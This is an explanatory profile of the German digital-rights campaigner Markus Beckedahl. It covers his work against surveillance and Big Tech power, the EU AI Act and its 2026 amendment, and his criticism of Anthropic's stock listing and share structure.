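# Markus Beckedahl on the EU AI Act, digital rights and Big Tech power

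## Beckedahl's work: netzpolitik.org, re:publica and the Zentrum

Markus Beckedahl is a German publicist and campaigner for digital rights. He has an IT background, according to the author note to *Jenseits der Plattformlogik*, his essay on democratic alternatives to the big platforms. He founded the news site netzpolitik.org in 2002 and co-founded the internet conference re:publica, which first met in April 2007. In 2025 he started the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie (Centre for Digital Rights and Democracy, or the Zentrum), a non-profit in Berlin. His work on AI grew out of two older concerns, state surveillance and the power of Big Tech (the few very large technology companies, mostly American, that run the main platforms and cloud services). Both concerns shape what he says about the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), the European Union's general law on AI.

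"Digital rights" in Germany usually means *digitale Grundrechte*, the fundamental rights of the constitution and EU law as they apply online, such as private communication, free expression and control over one's own data. The Federal Constitutional Court established a legal basis for the idea in 1983, when it derived a right to "informational self-determination" from the constitution. Campaigners often add consumer protection. *Digital rights activists are not luddites* (Haas, 2021) does so when introducing the work of Digitale Gesellschaft, an association Beckedahl co-founded.

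Beckedahl's own case for these rights draws on East German history. In *Für eine digitale Bürgerrechtsbewegung* ("For a digital civil rights movement"), De Bastion and Beckedahl (2015) compared modern surveillance with that of the Stasi, the East German secret police. They wrote that someone whose letter the Stasi had opened could see the damaged envelope, and most East Germans knew that a neighbour or colleague might be informing on them. People notice nothing when an agency copies their e-mails and runs them through algorithms. The comparison is about how visible the surveillance is, and has little to do with how harshly each kind of state treats the people it watches. People can't object to invisible surveillance until somebody makes it public, which is roughly the job netzpolitik.org took on.

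### A news site with a cause

netzpolitik.org began as a simple news blog and grew into a platform for internet policy. In its early years it belonged to Beckedahl's own firm, newthinking communications, which Hooffacker (2010), in *Laudatio auf Markus Beckedahl*, a prize speech, called an internet agency with political ambitions. By then it was the most linked-to blog in the German-speaking blog scene. Hooffacker also recalled a clash with the national railway, Deutsche Bahn. In 2009 Beckedahl had put online an internal memo by Berlin's data protection commissioner about the company's data scandal.

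He has never presented the site as neutral. In *Journalistische Objektivität* (2016), an interview with the Luxembourg magazine forum, he said that netzpolitik.org was guided by the German press code but regarded objective reporting, which he called a mantra of German journalism, as an illusion. He added that a conservative internet policy would demand the opposite of what he and his colleagues wanted. He is open about being an advocate, and his factual claims need the same checking as any other advocate's.

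netzpolitik.org relies on donations and regularly publishes its accounts. In its report on income and spending for the third quarter of 2026, *Unsere Einnahmen und Ausgaben und Druck im Kessel* (2026), the editors were looking for 300 more supporters.

### The treason investigation of 2015

In February and April 2015, netzpolitik.org published two articles by its reporter Andre Meister, along with internal documents of the Bundesamt für Verfassungsschutz, Germany's domestic intelligence service. The first article covered secret funding for what the service called mass data analysis of internet content. The second described a new unit meant to extend the service's surveillance of the internet, including social networks.

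On 30 July the site announced that it had received a letter from the Federal Prosecutor General, Germany's highest prosecutor, whose office was investigating Beckedahl, Meister and an unknown source on suspicion of treason. As far as the two journalists had known, they were only witnesses in the case, but prosecutors now regarded them as joint principals. Under German law, treason (*Landesverrat*) means betraying state secrets in a way that endangers the country's external security.

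Several thousand people soon demonstrated for netzpolitik.org, and politicians and other journalists took its side. On 4 August the justice minister, Heiko Maas, forced the prosecutor general, Harald Range, into retirement. The prosecutors had dropped the investigation by the time Enno Park interviewed Beckedahl for the weekly *Jungle World* that September (Park (2015), in *Die Kontrolle fehlt*). No court decided whether the documents were state secrets, so the affair did not settle whether the surveillance plans were legal.

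Supporters sent netzpolitik.org more than 100,000 euros within ten days to cover its legal costs from the attempt to prosecute a leak, according to the trade magazine Journalist (2018), which called the site the winner of the affair. Beckedahl told the magazine that the scandal had raised the site's reputation and that the donations had let it enlarge its small newsroom and put more emphasis on quality.

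In 2021 the civil liberties association Humanistische Union gave netzpolitik.org its Fritz Bauer Prize. In its acceptance speech (Humanistische Union, 2021), the site attacked surveillance laws and called "surveillance capitalism", the business of making money from data about people's behaviour, a terrible model for social infrastructure. By then the newsroom treated state and corporate surveillance as a single subject.

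### When he left

Beckedahl led netzpolitik.org until July 2022, and Anna Biselli and Daniel Leisegang took over as joint editors-in-chief in August. He stayed on for a time, which probably explains why some outdated online descriptions still have him working there. Netzpolitik.org announced his departure in mid-March 2024, the week the European Parliament approved the AI Act, and published his farewell, which it called his last text there for the time being.

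His biographies from 2026 fit this. His biography for nr26, the 2026 conference of the journalists' association Netzwerk Recherche, describes him as the long-time editor-in-chief who built up netzpolitik.org, and calls the Zentrum his "new project". *Markus Beckedahl*, a speaker profile from the Berlin electronics fair IFA, lists his current posts at re:publica and the Zentrum, and mentions netzpolitik.org only as a site he founded.

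Most of the AI Act's time in operation, including the fight over its later amendment, came after Beckedahl left netzpolitik.org. Other people wrote the site's coverage of the Act since then, so it shouldn't be read as a statement of his views, however much they may agree with him.

### Inside the institutions

Beckedahl has also worked within official bodies. In 2010 the Green Party named him to the Bundestag's study commission on "Internet and Digital Society", a panel in which members of parliament and outside experts prepare a subject for legislation. According to Hooffacker, his fellow members included the activist padeluun, Dieter Gorny for the music industry and Wolf-Dieter Ring of the Bavarian media regulator, so he sat with people some of whose interests conflicted with his own. He served until 2013, according to Berliner Festspiele's *Markus Beckedahl* (2018). He also joined the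 media council of the broadcasting regulator for Berlin and Brandenburg in 2010 and still held that seat in January 2018.

Also in 2010, he and colleagues including Andre Meister founded Digitale Gesellschaft ("Digital Society"), an association for civil rights and consumer protection in internet policy. Beckedahl wanted to put more effective pressure on politics and business and to reach people who did not follow internet policy. He modelled the association partly on Greenpeace and did not want a mass-membership club like the ADAC, the German motoring association. In May 2012 it had about thirty members. Beckedahl defended the small number, arguing that the group should build its infrastructure before opening up. The Chaos Communication Congress speaker biography *Markus Beckedahl* lists him in late 2011 as the association's chair and as a partner and senior consultant at newthinking.

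The association's best-known early campaign was against ACTA, an international treaty on enforcing copyright and trademarks. Beckedahl wrote in *How-To: Build an Anti-ACTA-Campaign*, a piece for the blogging network Global Voices, that the main goal was a broad coalition of people who opposed the treaty for different reasons. The European Parliament rejected ACTA in July 2012. Protests had spread across much of Europe, so the association's thirty people in Berlin cannot take the credit, but Beckedahl kept using the coalition approach. In 2013 the association demonstrated at Checkpoint Charlie against PRISM, the American surveillance programme, during President Obama's visit to Berlin. Beckedahl has also campaigned against internet filters and face recognition.

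### re:publica as a forum for AI debates

The people behind netzpolitik.org and another blog, Spreeblick, started re:publica as a meeting of bloggers. About 700 visitors came in 2007 and more than 7,000 in 2015. In 2025 the organisers counted 30,000 visitors over three days, with more than 650 sessions and over 1,200 speakers. The festival has since spread beyond Berlin, with editions scheduled in Vienna, Düsseldorf and Los Angeles for autumn 2026. The next Berlin festival is scheduled for May 2027.

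Beckedahl is head of curation at re:publica. He therefore influences which questions are discussed there, and how a large part of the German-speaking audience for internet policy encounters AI. His role does not mean he shares the speakers' opinions, since a programme of 650 sessions could not express one person's view.

Several sessions from 2026 show the range. At the Berlin festival, Geraldine de Bastion, Beckedahl's 2015 co-author, talked with the British journalist Carole Cadwalladr about investigating "techno-authoritarianism", the use of digital technology and the power of its owners for authoritarian ends. On 2 October, at the first re:publica Vienna, Aya Jaff gave a talk titled *Niemand hat "Krieg" gesagt* ("Nobody said 'war'"). According to the summary in re:publica Vienna's *Programme*, she argued that no one declares a state of war any more and that militarisation instead spreads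 into everyday life through grants, partnerships and product updates.

The next morning Katrin Fritsch, Gwendolin Barnard and Julia Kloiber discussed AI directly. re:publica Vienna's announcement, *KI: Macht, Mythen, Missverständnisse* ("AI: power, myths, misunderstandings"), described an hour on common stories about the technology. The questions were what power really stands behind AI, which myths distort the public's understanding of it, and what follows for democracy, the environment and work. The announcement doesn't include the speakers' answers, but its questions treat AI as a matter of who holds power over whom. They don't cover the possibility that an AI system might escape human control.

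That is close to Beckedahl's own approach, though it is unclear how much he shaped the Vienna programme. Andreas Gebhard, another re:publica founder, opened that edition with Barbara Blaha and Leonhard Dobusch. According to Moment.at's *re:publica Vienna 2026 für alle* (2026), recordings of the talks are free to watch, so people without tickets can hear the arguments too.

Beckedahl also speaks in his own name. On 7 September 2026 he gave a half-hour talk at IFA, the Berlin electronics fair, on how digitally sovereign Europe is and who really controls people's digital lives. The talk was part of the fair's track on AI and the future of technology.

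re:publica's work with IFA also raises the question of its own ties to the industry. The festival has drawn public money from the regional media fund Medienboard Berlin-Brandenburg and from the Federal Agency for Civic Education, and its website invites organisations to become partners. In 2026 it put on its own programme at IFA for the first time, under the motto "Tech we love – and should question", and argued that AI, smart glasses and consumer technology change more than the devices themselves. The organisers present working with a trade fair that exists to sell electronics as a chance to bring criticism to the sellers. A critic might reply that the fair gains a reputation for open-mindedness while giving up little. Neither view settles whether Google, Microsoft or another company that Beckedahl attacks has paid to appear at re:publica itself. Holding him to his own standard would require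 going through the festival's partner lists year by year.

### The Zentrum

Since 2025 Beckedahl has had an organisation to challenge Big Tech, the Zentrum. It is a gGmbH, a limited company with charitable status, and he is its managing director. His deputy, Benjamin von der Ahe, was also a co-founder of Digitale Gesellschaft. The Zentrum's profile on a jobs site, *Center for Digital Rights and Democracy*, divides its work into a media service that gives journalists quick analysis, the development of new stories to counter Big Tech's, and alliances with business and civil society. Much of this is communication meant to change how people talk about digital technology, on the assumption that policy will follow.

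The Zentrum also lobbies. German law requires organisations that regularly seek to influence parliament or government to register. In its first self-description in the register, from March (Lobbyregister, 2026), the Zentrum wrote that a few technology companies determined what people see and believe, and that its task was to create a critical public and put pressure on companies and politicians. By July it used drier wording, giving its overriding aim as limiting the structural power of Big Tech in Germany and ending technological dependence, and saying openly that it influences legislation to this end (Lobbyregister, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2026).

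The July entry contains three proposals. Two concern digital sovereignty: public funding for open, decentralised social platforms, and a federal strategy for relying less on American cloud and office software. The third, which the Zentrum sent to the Bundestag and the digital ministry in May 2026, is about "companion AI", meaning systems that detect a user's emotions and personal needs in a continuing conversation and respond to them. The Zentrum sees risks to health, privacy and independent judgement when such systems keep users by flattering them, imitating a human partner or encouraging addiction. It asks for several changes to the laws on digital services and unfair competition.

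The Zentrum's lobbying operation is tiny. For 2025 it reported spending at most 10,000 euros and employing the equivalent of a tenth of a full-time post.

Beckedahl makes the Zentrum's finances part of his message. Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *Anthropic-Börsengang stellt erneut die digitale Machtfrage* (2026) is his criticism of the AI company Anthropic on the day it went public. In it, he wrote that the Zentrum lives mainly on donations and contrasted Anthropic's billions with the support of the individual reader. The appeal for money in Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *Big Tech hat Geld, Netzwerke und direkten Zugang zur Politik* (2026) makes the same contrast.

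Donations did fund the Zentrum in 2025, but nearly all the money came from the Demokratie-Stiftung Campact, a foundation linked to the campaigning organisation Campact. It gave between 260,001 and 270,000 euros of a total between 290,001 and 300,000, or roughly 87 to 93 percent. Everyone else gave at most about 40,000 euros. The Zentrum received no public grants above 10,000 euros. This funding does not make it dependent on the industry it criticises, and a single large backer is common in a start-up year. But in 2025 the Zentrum depended far more on one foundation than on small donors, and only the 2026 accounts will show whether that has changed.

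## Automated surveillance and the EU AI Act

Beckedahl has long campaigned against systems that check everybody to catch a few offenders. These systems examine people who have given no reason for suspicion, and when they check millions of people, even a small error rate produces many mistakes. Once a system is running, whoever controls it can use it to look for something else.

He made this case most fully against upload filters, software that checks what users post before it appears and blocks whatever it classes as unlawful. The same reasoning fits face recognition in public places and chat control, the critics' name for EU plans to have private messages scanned for child sexual abuse material, but this is an inference from what he said about filters. Although he has campaigned against face recognition, no detailed statement by him on either subject has turned up, nor any reply to the police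 or to child-protection groups.

### Upload filters

The fight over filters concerned Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive. As Verfassungsblog's *Urheberrechtsreform und Upload-Filter* (2020) explained, commercial hosting platforms must obtain licences for the protected works their users upload. A platform that can't get a licence is liable for its users' infringements unless it meets high industry standards for keeping the works off its service, which in practice means filtering.

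Beckedahl gave his view while the directive was still a draft, probably in 2017, in an interview with the British journalist Glyn Moody, *CopyBuzz Launch @ re:publica*. He granted that the idea behind filters might be understandable, but thought them the most dangerous part of the reform. The software of the time could recognise existing images, if not perfectly. Memes and photomontages alter those images, and a filter that matched loosely enough would block the altered versions too. Lawyers and courts argue about whether a remix infringes copyright or counts as free expression. With filters, Facebook or Google would decide this before publication, and he expected parodies, remixes and quotations to be blocked. Somebody would also know who uploads what. Filters could thus become part of a "censorship and control infrastructure".

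The worry about new uses had some basis. In March 2019, days before the European Parliament voted on the copyright directive that would require upload filters, the EU's justice commissioner, Věra Jourová, argued that such filters could have prevented the terrorist attack in Christchurch.

Beckedahl wanted a right to remix, possibly modelled on fair use in American law. He told Moody that political remixes and memes were perfectly legal in the United States and forbidden in the EU. This overstated the contrast, because American courts decide fair use case by case and EU law already allowed member states to exempt parody.

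Markus Beckedahl campaigned actively against the reform (re:publica, *#rp19 speaker Markus Beckedahl*, 2019). On 23 March 2019 more than 170,000 people demonstrated across Europe, about 40,000 of them in Berlin by the organisers' count. Parliament passed the directive three days later.

Supporters of the EU copyright reform also wanted to curb Big Tech. Rusche and Scheufen (2019), in *Die Ökonomie des neuen EU-Urheberrechts*, thought it sensible to reform copyright to limit the power of wealthy digital companies. Beckedahl attacks the same power, so the dispute was about how to limit it. Licences move money from platforms to the owners of works, but filters leave the platforms deciding what users may publish. A company that already has filtering software can also bear the cost more easily than a small rival.

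Lawmakers and judges later addressed part of his objection. The directive protects quotation, parody and pastiche. According to the legal news site LTO, Germany's implementing law makes platforms liable in principle for everything users upload, unless they seek licences and block works when the owners ask. It exempts various minor uses and uploads that users mark as permitted, and adds complaint procedures and penalties for misuse. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice upheld Article 17 on the understanding that filters must be able to tell lawful uploads from unlawful ones. Beckedahl's forecast to Moody, "Goodbye user-generated content", proved too bleak. His point about who decides has held up better, because a user whose parody is removed still has to complain to the platform that removed it.

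### Chat control

The European Commission proposed its regulation on child sexual abuse material in May 2022. Tuchtfeld (2022) explained that it would reach almost every common means of digital communication because the test is whether a service carries a significant risk of being used for abuse, not how much abuse occurs there. On services without end-to-end encryption, such as ordinary e-mail, algorithms on the provider's servers would look for abuse images and for grooming, an adult's attempt to win a child's trust for sexual purposes. Suspicious messages would go to a new EU centre, which would pass on those that were not plainly unfounded. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and recipient can read a message, so the scan would have to run on the user's phone or computer.

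Child-protection groups have a serious case for scanning. An abuse image records a crime, and every copy passed on harms the victim again. Reports from platforms have led police to abusers, but while scanning is voluntary, those reports depend on whether each company chooses to scan.

The objection about errors applies more to some searches than to others. To find known images, the software compares a digital fingerprint of each file with fingerprints of material that investigators have already confirmed as abuse, and it seldom makes a mistake. New images and grooming are much harder to detect, because the software must distinguish abuse from a family's beach photographs or messages between two teenagers. Critics of the proposal warned that false reports would overload investigators, and pointed out that young people had already come under suspicion for messages they had exchanged consensually.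 The objection to searching without cause would apply even if the software never made a mistake, because it would still scan the messages of people whom nobody suspects.

Beckedahl wrote about a related subject, invisible surveillance, in a 2015 essay with Geraldine de Bastion. Chat control would be less secret than the e-mail surveillance they described because it would be based on a published law, but users would still not see which of their messages a machine had flagged.

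To pass, the proposal needs the support of at least 55 percent of member states, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. The journalist Rosso described Germany's opposition as decisive. In November 2025 the governments agreed on a negotiating position that would let providers continue scanning voluntarily but not require it. They still had to negotiate with the Parliament, and it is unclear how far those talks had progressed by late 2026.

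### Face recognition and false alarms

Remote biometric identification means recognising people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database. Even a system that rarely makes mistakes can produce mostly false alerts, because far more innocent people than wanted ones pass the cameras. Suppose, in an invented example that is not Beckedahl's, that cameras at a station scan 100,000 passers-by, 10 of whom are on a wanted list. If the system recognises 90 percent of the wanted people and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else, it flags 9 wanted people and about 100 others. Of the roughly 109 alerts the police receive, about eleven in every twelve point to the wrong person.

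The result depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. If that rate fell to 0.01 percent, the system would produce about 10 false alerts and 9 correct ones, and many police officers would call that useful. Better technology therefore weakens the argument from errors, but not the argument about searching without cause, because the cameras would still read the faces of 99,990 people whom nobody was looking for.

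German police tested such a system at Berlin's Südkreuz station in 2017 and 2018. According to the Austrian newspaper Kurier, it had a hit rate of 80 percent and a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent. With 179,000 travellers a day, that means 179 false alarms daily, which Kurier counted as unfounded police checks. The number of actual checks would probably be lower, because an officer can compare the two pictures first and dismiss some alerts. Jungle World, citing the interior ministry, gave a hit rate of 70 percent. It also explained that reducing false alarms lowers the hit rate, because the operator sets how similar two faces must be before the system reports a match. A low threshold produces too many false matches, and a high one misses too many wanted people.

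Police forces can point to results from face recognition. Zalnieriute's *Power and Protest* cites a report by Indian police that the technology let them identify 3,000 missing children in New Delhi within four days in 2018. The same chapter records that South Wales Police scanned more than 50,000 faces at mass gatherings between January and August 2019 and identified nine people for arrest, about one for every 5,500 faces. The Delhi figure comes from the force that ran the system, but if it is right, few other methods could match it. The Welsh result is harder to assess without knowing what the nine had done and whether officers could have found them some other way.

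A spokesperson for Germany's interior ministry told Fortune (2020) that face recognition was "a very useful tool" for police work, and that the ministry wanted a public debate before passing a law. Around that time, London's Metropolitan Police announced that it was introducing the technology too. Nick Ephgrave, an assistant commissioner, spoke of a duty to use new technology to keep people safe and cited research showing public support.

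Hesse has since gone beyond a trial, becoming the first German state to use live face recognition in summer 2025, around Frankfurt's main station. A Bundestag paper critical of the technology called this a dam breaking and warned that permitting it would end the right to anonymity in public. A federal draft law would also let police compare a suspect's face with pictures on the internet. Verfassungsblog's *„Aber die Journalisten dürfen das doch auch"* (2026) objected that the draft left open which data the police could use, how reliable the software had to be and who would check the matches. Those gaps matter because searching billions of pictures instead of a short wanted list gives the software far more chances to find somebody who merely looks like the suspect.

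### What the AI Act allows

Beckedahl has made a general call to apply existing laws to AI suppliers, but no statement of his has turned up on what he wanted from the Commission's proposal for the AI Act, how he judged the 2024 law or what he thinks of the 2026 amendment. The Act can still be assessed by how far it meets his objection to filters.

The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. The Parliament asked for extensive changes in summer 2023, and negotiators reached a compromise that December, according to Humanistische Union's *Künstliche Intelligenz menschenrechtlich einhegen*. The Act sorts uses of AI by risk and bans those it classes as an unacceptable risk, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified disadvantages. High-risk systems, which include software for choosing job applicants and many police tools, may go on the market only if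 they meet requirements on data quality, documentation, accuracy and human oversight. The main duty for chatbots and some other systems is to tell people they are dealing with a machine. Most remaining uses carry few duties or none.

Plattform Lernende Systeme's *AI Act der Europäischen Union* (2024) explains that general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, have their own rules, which depend on computing power. If training a model takes more than 10^25 operations, the law presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk" and gives its developer extra duties.

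The EU AI Act's lists of banned and high-risk uses include neither copyright filters on platforms nor message scanning by providers. Face recognition is the only system discussed so far that the Act regulates closely.

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans police from using real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces, with exceptions. *Biometrische Gesichtserkennung im öffentlichen Raum* (Bauer, 2021) describes the exceptions the Commission first proposed. Under that proposal, police could use the technology to search for specific victims of crime or missing children, avert an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and trace suspects in crimes on the European arrest warrant list. The final text extended the search for missing children to missing people of any age. It also replaced the list of crimes with a shorter one and required that the suspected offence carry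 a maximum sentence of at least four years. Police need approval from a court or an independent authority, but in urgent cases they may start first and request it within 24 hours.

Police can use the exceptions only if their member state passes a law allowing it, and each state may allow fewer of them or none. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a German association that goes to court over civil liberties, told the Bundestag that both EU law and the German constitution left room for a national ban.

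The European Parliament approved the Act on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions (Wedel, *Rechtliche Rahmenbedingungen für KI in der EU*, 2024). The same day, AlgorithmWatch's *Offener Brief* (2024) warned members of the Bundestag that the Act's exceptions could lead to more public surveillance across Europe. *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* (2024), a guide by EDRi, a European network of digital-rights groups, raised the fear that the exceptions might legitimise such surveillance.

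This is close to what Beckedahl said about filters as infrastructure. To find a kidnapped child, cameras must already be installed in the station, and they must scan every face until the child walks past. The exceptions limit whom the police may look for but do much less to limit whose faces the system scans. Defenders of the Act can answer that police also tap telephones, and that the usual protection against abuse is a court order, not a ban on the technology. But a wiretap records only a suspect and anyone they talk to, while a camera at a busy station scans everyone who catches a train.

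Police can also run face recognition on recorded footage. Biometric Update's *AI Act facial recognition loopholes are an 'attack on civil rights'* reported that Svenja Hahn, a German liberal member of the European Parliament, objected that the text now let police do this without court approval. She said negotiators had not agreed to this in December. The final Act treats such searches as high-risk and normally requires approval within 48 hours. It exempts the first identification of a possible suspect from evidence tied directly to the crime, so Hahn's criticism still applies to one of the most common reasons for running a search.

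### The Digital Omnibus on AI

The Act came into force on 1 August 2024 and was to apply in stages, with all of its rules in effect from 2 August 2027, according to a Bundestag document that predates the amendment. The South Tyrolean news site stol.it (2025) reported that the first stage, including the bans, began on 2 February 2025. Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed changing that timetable, which led to the Digital Omnibus on AI, the 2026 amendment that postpones and loosens parts of the Act. *Die KI-VO im Omnibus* (Schoebel 2026) describes the plan as it stood in March. The high-risk duties would begin only after the Commission had confirmed that technical standards for meeting them existed. Systems that are high-risk because of how people use them would then have six months to comply, and AI built into regulated products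 would have twelve. Even without that confirmation, the duties would apply to the first group by 2 December 2027 and to the second by 2 August 2028. The delay from the original timetable would be up to sixteen months for the first group and a year for the second.

The Commission also proposed lighter duties for smaller companies. Under its plan, firms would no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI, and governments would instead have to encourage such knowledge. Late in the negotiations, lawmakers were considering tightening the law by banning sexualised deepfakes (realistic fake images or videos of real people).

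Industry had asked for much of this. BVDW, an association of digital businesses, welcomed the simplifications and the relief for small and medium-sized companies in its German lobby register entry *Anpassung der KI-Verordnung im Rahmen des Digital Omnibus für mehr Praxistauglichkeit* (2025). The case for waiting is practical. If a company has to prove its system is accurate enough before anyone has settled how to measure accuracy, it must guess, and a large firm can afford a wrong guess more easily than a small one. Plattform Lernende Systeme had named the slowing of innovation as a challenge in 2024. Others think a delay isn't enough. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, published by Verfassungsblog on 1 September 2026, complained of overregulation and excessive demands on high-risk systems.

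Digitale Gesellschaft (2025), the association Beckedahl co-founded, took the opposite position in an open letter published in November 2025. It urged the Commission to stop all attempts to reopen the AI Act and the EU's data protection rules, and to enforce existing protections. The letter isn't evidence of Beckedahl's own view of the Omnibus.

The complaints about overregulation and police exceptions concern different parts of the Act. It may well burden a small firm selling recruitment software with too much paperwork and also leave the police too much freedom. But the postponement of the high-risk rules connects the two complaints, because it covers police tools as well as business software. *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts*, published on Verfassungsblog on 2 September 2026, argued that police systems for automated data analysis regularly count as high-risk AI already, and noted that the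 federal and state governments were writing new rules for their use. Under the dates planned in March, police could use such systems until December 2027 without having to meet the Act's requirements on accuracy and human oversight. The delay does not affect the ban on live face recognition, which has applied, with its exceptions, since February 2025.

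## Big Tech power and the companies' warnings about AI

Police data analysis involves both of Beckedahl's main concerns, surveillance and corporate power. Police in several German states already use software from Palantir, an American company, to search and combine large stores of data. In *Die Entkernung der Demokratie* ("The hollowing out of democracy"), Beckedahl (2025) warned that Germany was in theory one election away from far-right politicians running at least some state governments. They would inherit Palantir's software and could also use the data retention and biometric video surveillance that the federal government was planning.

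The essay appeared in the monthly *Blätter für deutsche und internationale Politik* and grew out of a talk to journalists in June 2025. In it, he also briefly assessed the AI Act, saying that it was by no means perfect and that politicians were weakening it before it could take effect.

### From platforms to AI

Beckedahl's criticism of Big Tech starts with dependence on its products. He wrote that 99 percent of computers in public administration run on Microsoft software, that Google, Microsoft and Amazon share the cloud market among themselves, and that more than 80 percent of people in Germany use WhatsApp. He cited no source for these figures. To illustrate the risk, he imagined journalists finding material about the Trump family in a future leak like the Panama Papers, the president imposing sanctions on their newsroom, and Microsoft switching off the newsroom's IT.

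Platform owners also have control over what the public sees, because they can change the algorithm that determines which posts reach many people. Beckedahl's example is X, where he says Elon Musk gave his own account an advantage while supporting Donald Trump's election campaign. Leaving is hard for any one user. Politicians and journalists, for instance, stay on X because the other group is there. Beckedahl, who once had more than 400,000 followers there, has stopped posting. Even so, he thought X's current influence in Germany almost harmless compared with a newsroom losing its computers.

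He extended this account to AI on 19 November 2026, when Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, went public. *Der größte Börsengang der Geschichte* (Bergt, 2026) described the listing as the largest ever. On the website of the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, Beckedahl complained that technology reporting often resembled a sports programme and that most coverage would be about the share price, whereas he wanted to discuss power. In his account, the plan is for a large part of all knowledge work, such as writing, analysis and programming, to pass through a single company, which takes a good cut. He hoped the plan would fail, because it can work only if customers become dependent on the supplier.

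Anthropic is still some way from achieving this ambition. Joris Leander Kanowski, Beckedahl's colleague, set out two conditions for its success in Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *Eine Wette darauf, wem die Zukunft gehört* (2026). Anthropic must keep its lead in developing models and turn that lead into a lasting business. OpenAI and Google are competing for the same customers. For now, Anthropic also depends on its customers. By Kanowski's figures, just five of them brought in a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

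### Contracts, shareholdings and philanthropy

Beckedahl counts Anthropic as Big Tech partly because computing contracts and mutual investments tie it to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Musk's SpaceX. Kanowski had collected the amounts, which Beckedahl did not give, from the listing documents. Anthropic has taken on commitments of more than $800 billion, running until 2045. Google, Amazon and Microsoft are to provide cloud computing worth at least $269 billion over the next decade, and the SpaceX contracts are worth up to $120.5 billion by 2029. Anthropic has also made large commitments for chips from AMD, Broadcom and Google. Amazon would own about a fifth of Anthropic if it converted all its bonds into shares, and Google owns about 7 percent.

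Jaff (2026), in *Anthropic*, a column for the economics magazine *Surplus*, put the commitments higher, at almost $900 billion, and quarterly revenue at $17 billion. At that rate, Anthropic would need about thirteen years to cover the commitments, even if it spent its revenue on nothing else. Revenue is growing fast, so it could take much less time, but the company has to keep growing to meet its obligations.

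The older companies gain from this arrangement both as shareholders and as suppliers. Amazon, for example, profits if Anthropic's shares rise and gets paid for the computing that Anthropic needs to grow. But Google sells its own Gemini models in competition with Claude, so Kanowski went too far in calling Anthropic and Big Tech a de facto joint venture. The shareholdings also bring less influence than their size suggests. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, Amazon and Google hold stock that normally carries no votes. Their power over Anthropic comes mainly from supplying it with computing.

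Beckedahl also wrote that Anthropic cooperates extremely closely with American authorities. In his article, Kanowski accused the company of having let the US military use its models in decisions about killing, but he also mentioned its public dispute with the defence department.

Finally, Beckedahl expects new "tech oligarchs", made rich by the listing, to put a lot of money into philanthropic projects that steer the debate about AI. He wrote that these projects are guaranteed to serve the donors' ideological and business interests more than the general public.

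Lichtenberg reported that each of Anthropic's seven co-founders held about 240 million shares and had pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity. Lichtenberg also equated 846.8 million shares with about 5 percent of the company, which implies that the co-founders together own roughly a tenth. At the $1.5 trillion valuation Kanowski expected, their pledges would be worth about $120 billion.

Beckedahl named no foundation or project, so his "guaranteed" is a prediction about how the money will be spent. The founders might spend most of it on vaccines. He also cannot object to donors paying for public argument in general, because the Zentrum exists to change how people talk about technology and got nearly all its money for 2025 from one foundation. His objection has to rest on two real differences, the size of the new fortunes and the donors' stake in the industry under debate.

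### Who controls Anthropic

Beckedahl wrote that seven people would have "total control" over Anthropic. Anthropic's preliminary prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), describes a more complicated arrangement with five classes of shares.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9 percent of the general vote in total | Yes |
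| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1 percent of the general vote | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |

The founders can therefore decide most shareholder votes, however others vote. Wise (2026), in *Anthropic IPO Live*, names them as Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah, and notes that any four can decide how to cast the 50.1 percent. If they cannot reach a majority, their votes are divided in the same proportions as those of public investors. Their voting share ends after 90 days with fewer than three founders still at the company.

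However, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, not the founders, chooses most of the directors. It has up to five trustees, who are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic. The lawyers who helped design it explained in Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that it would bring together experts in AI and ethics and gain its power over the board in stages. When Anthropic filed its prospectus in October 2026, the Trust had four members, including Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, and Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative.

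A company's board can normally dismiss its chief executive, so on paper, directors chosen by the Trust could remove Dario Amodei even if all seven founders objected. "Total control" is the wrong description of these rules. Kanowski's article adds to the confusion by using the Trust's name for the founders' controlling body.

It is harder to tell how independent the Trust would be in a real conflict. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, described the board shortly before the listing. The Trust could appoint four of the seven directors, but one of its seats was empty, and the chief executive, Amodei, had the casting vote in a tie. He would have won if the Trust's three directors had opposed the other three. The trustees choose their own successors, and the agreement that governs the Trust is not public. loops presumed that a large majority of shareholders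 could dissolve the Trust. If the founders' votes count for that purpose, their 50.1 percent would probably be too little to dissolve it alone but enough to stop everyone else from dissolving it.

People worried about AI safety have also criticized the arrangement. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a summary on an Effective Altruism Forum site, reports the complaint that the Trust and the board are weak, opaque and open to investors' influence.

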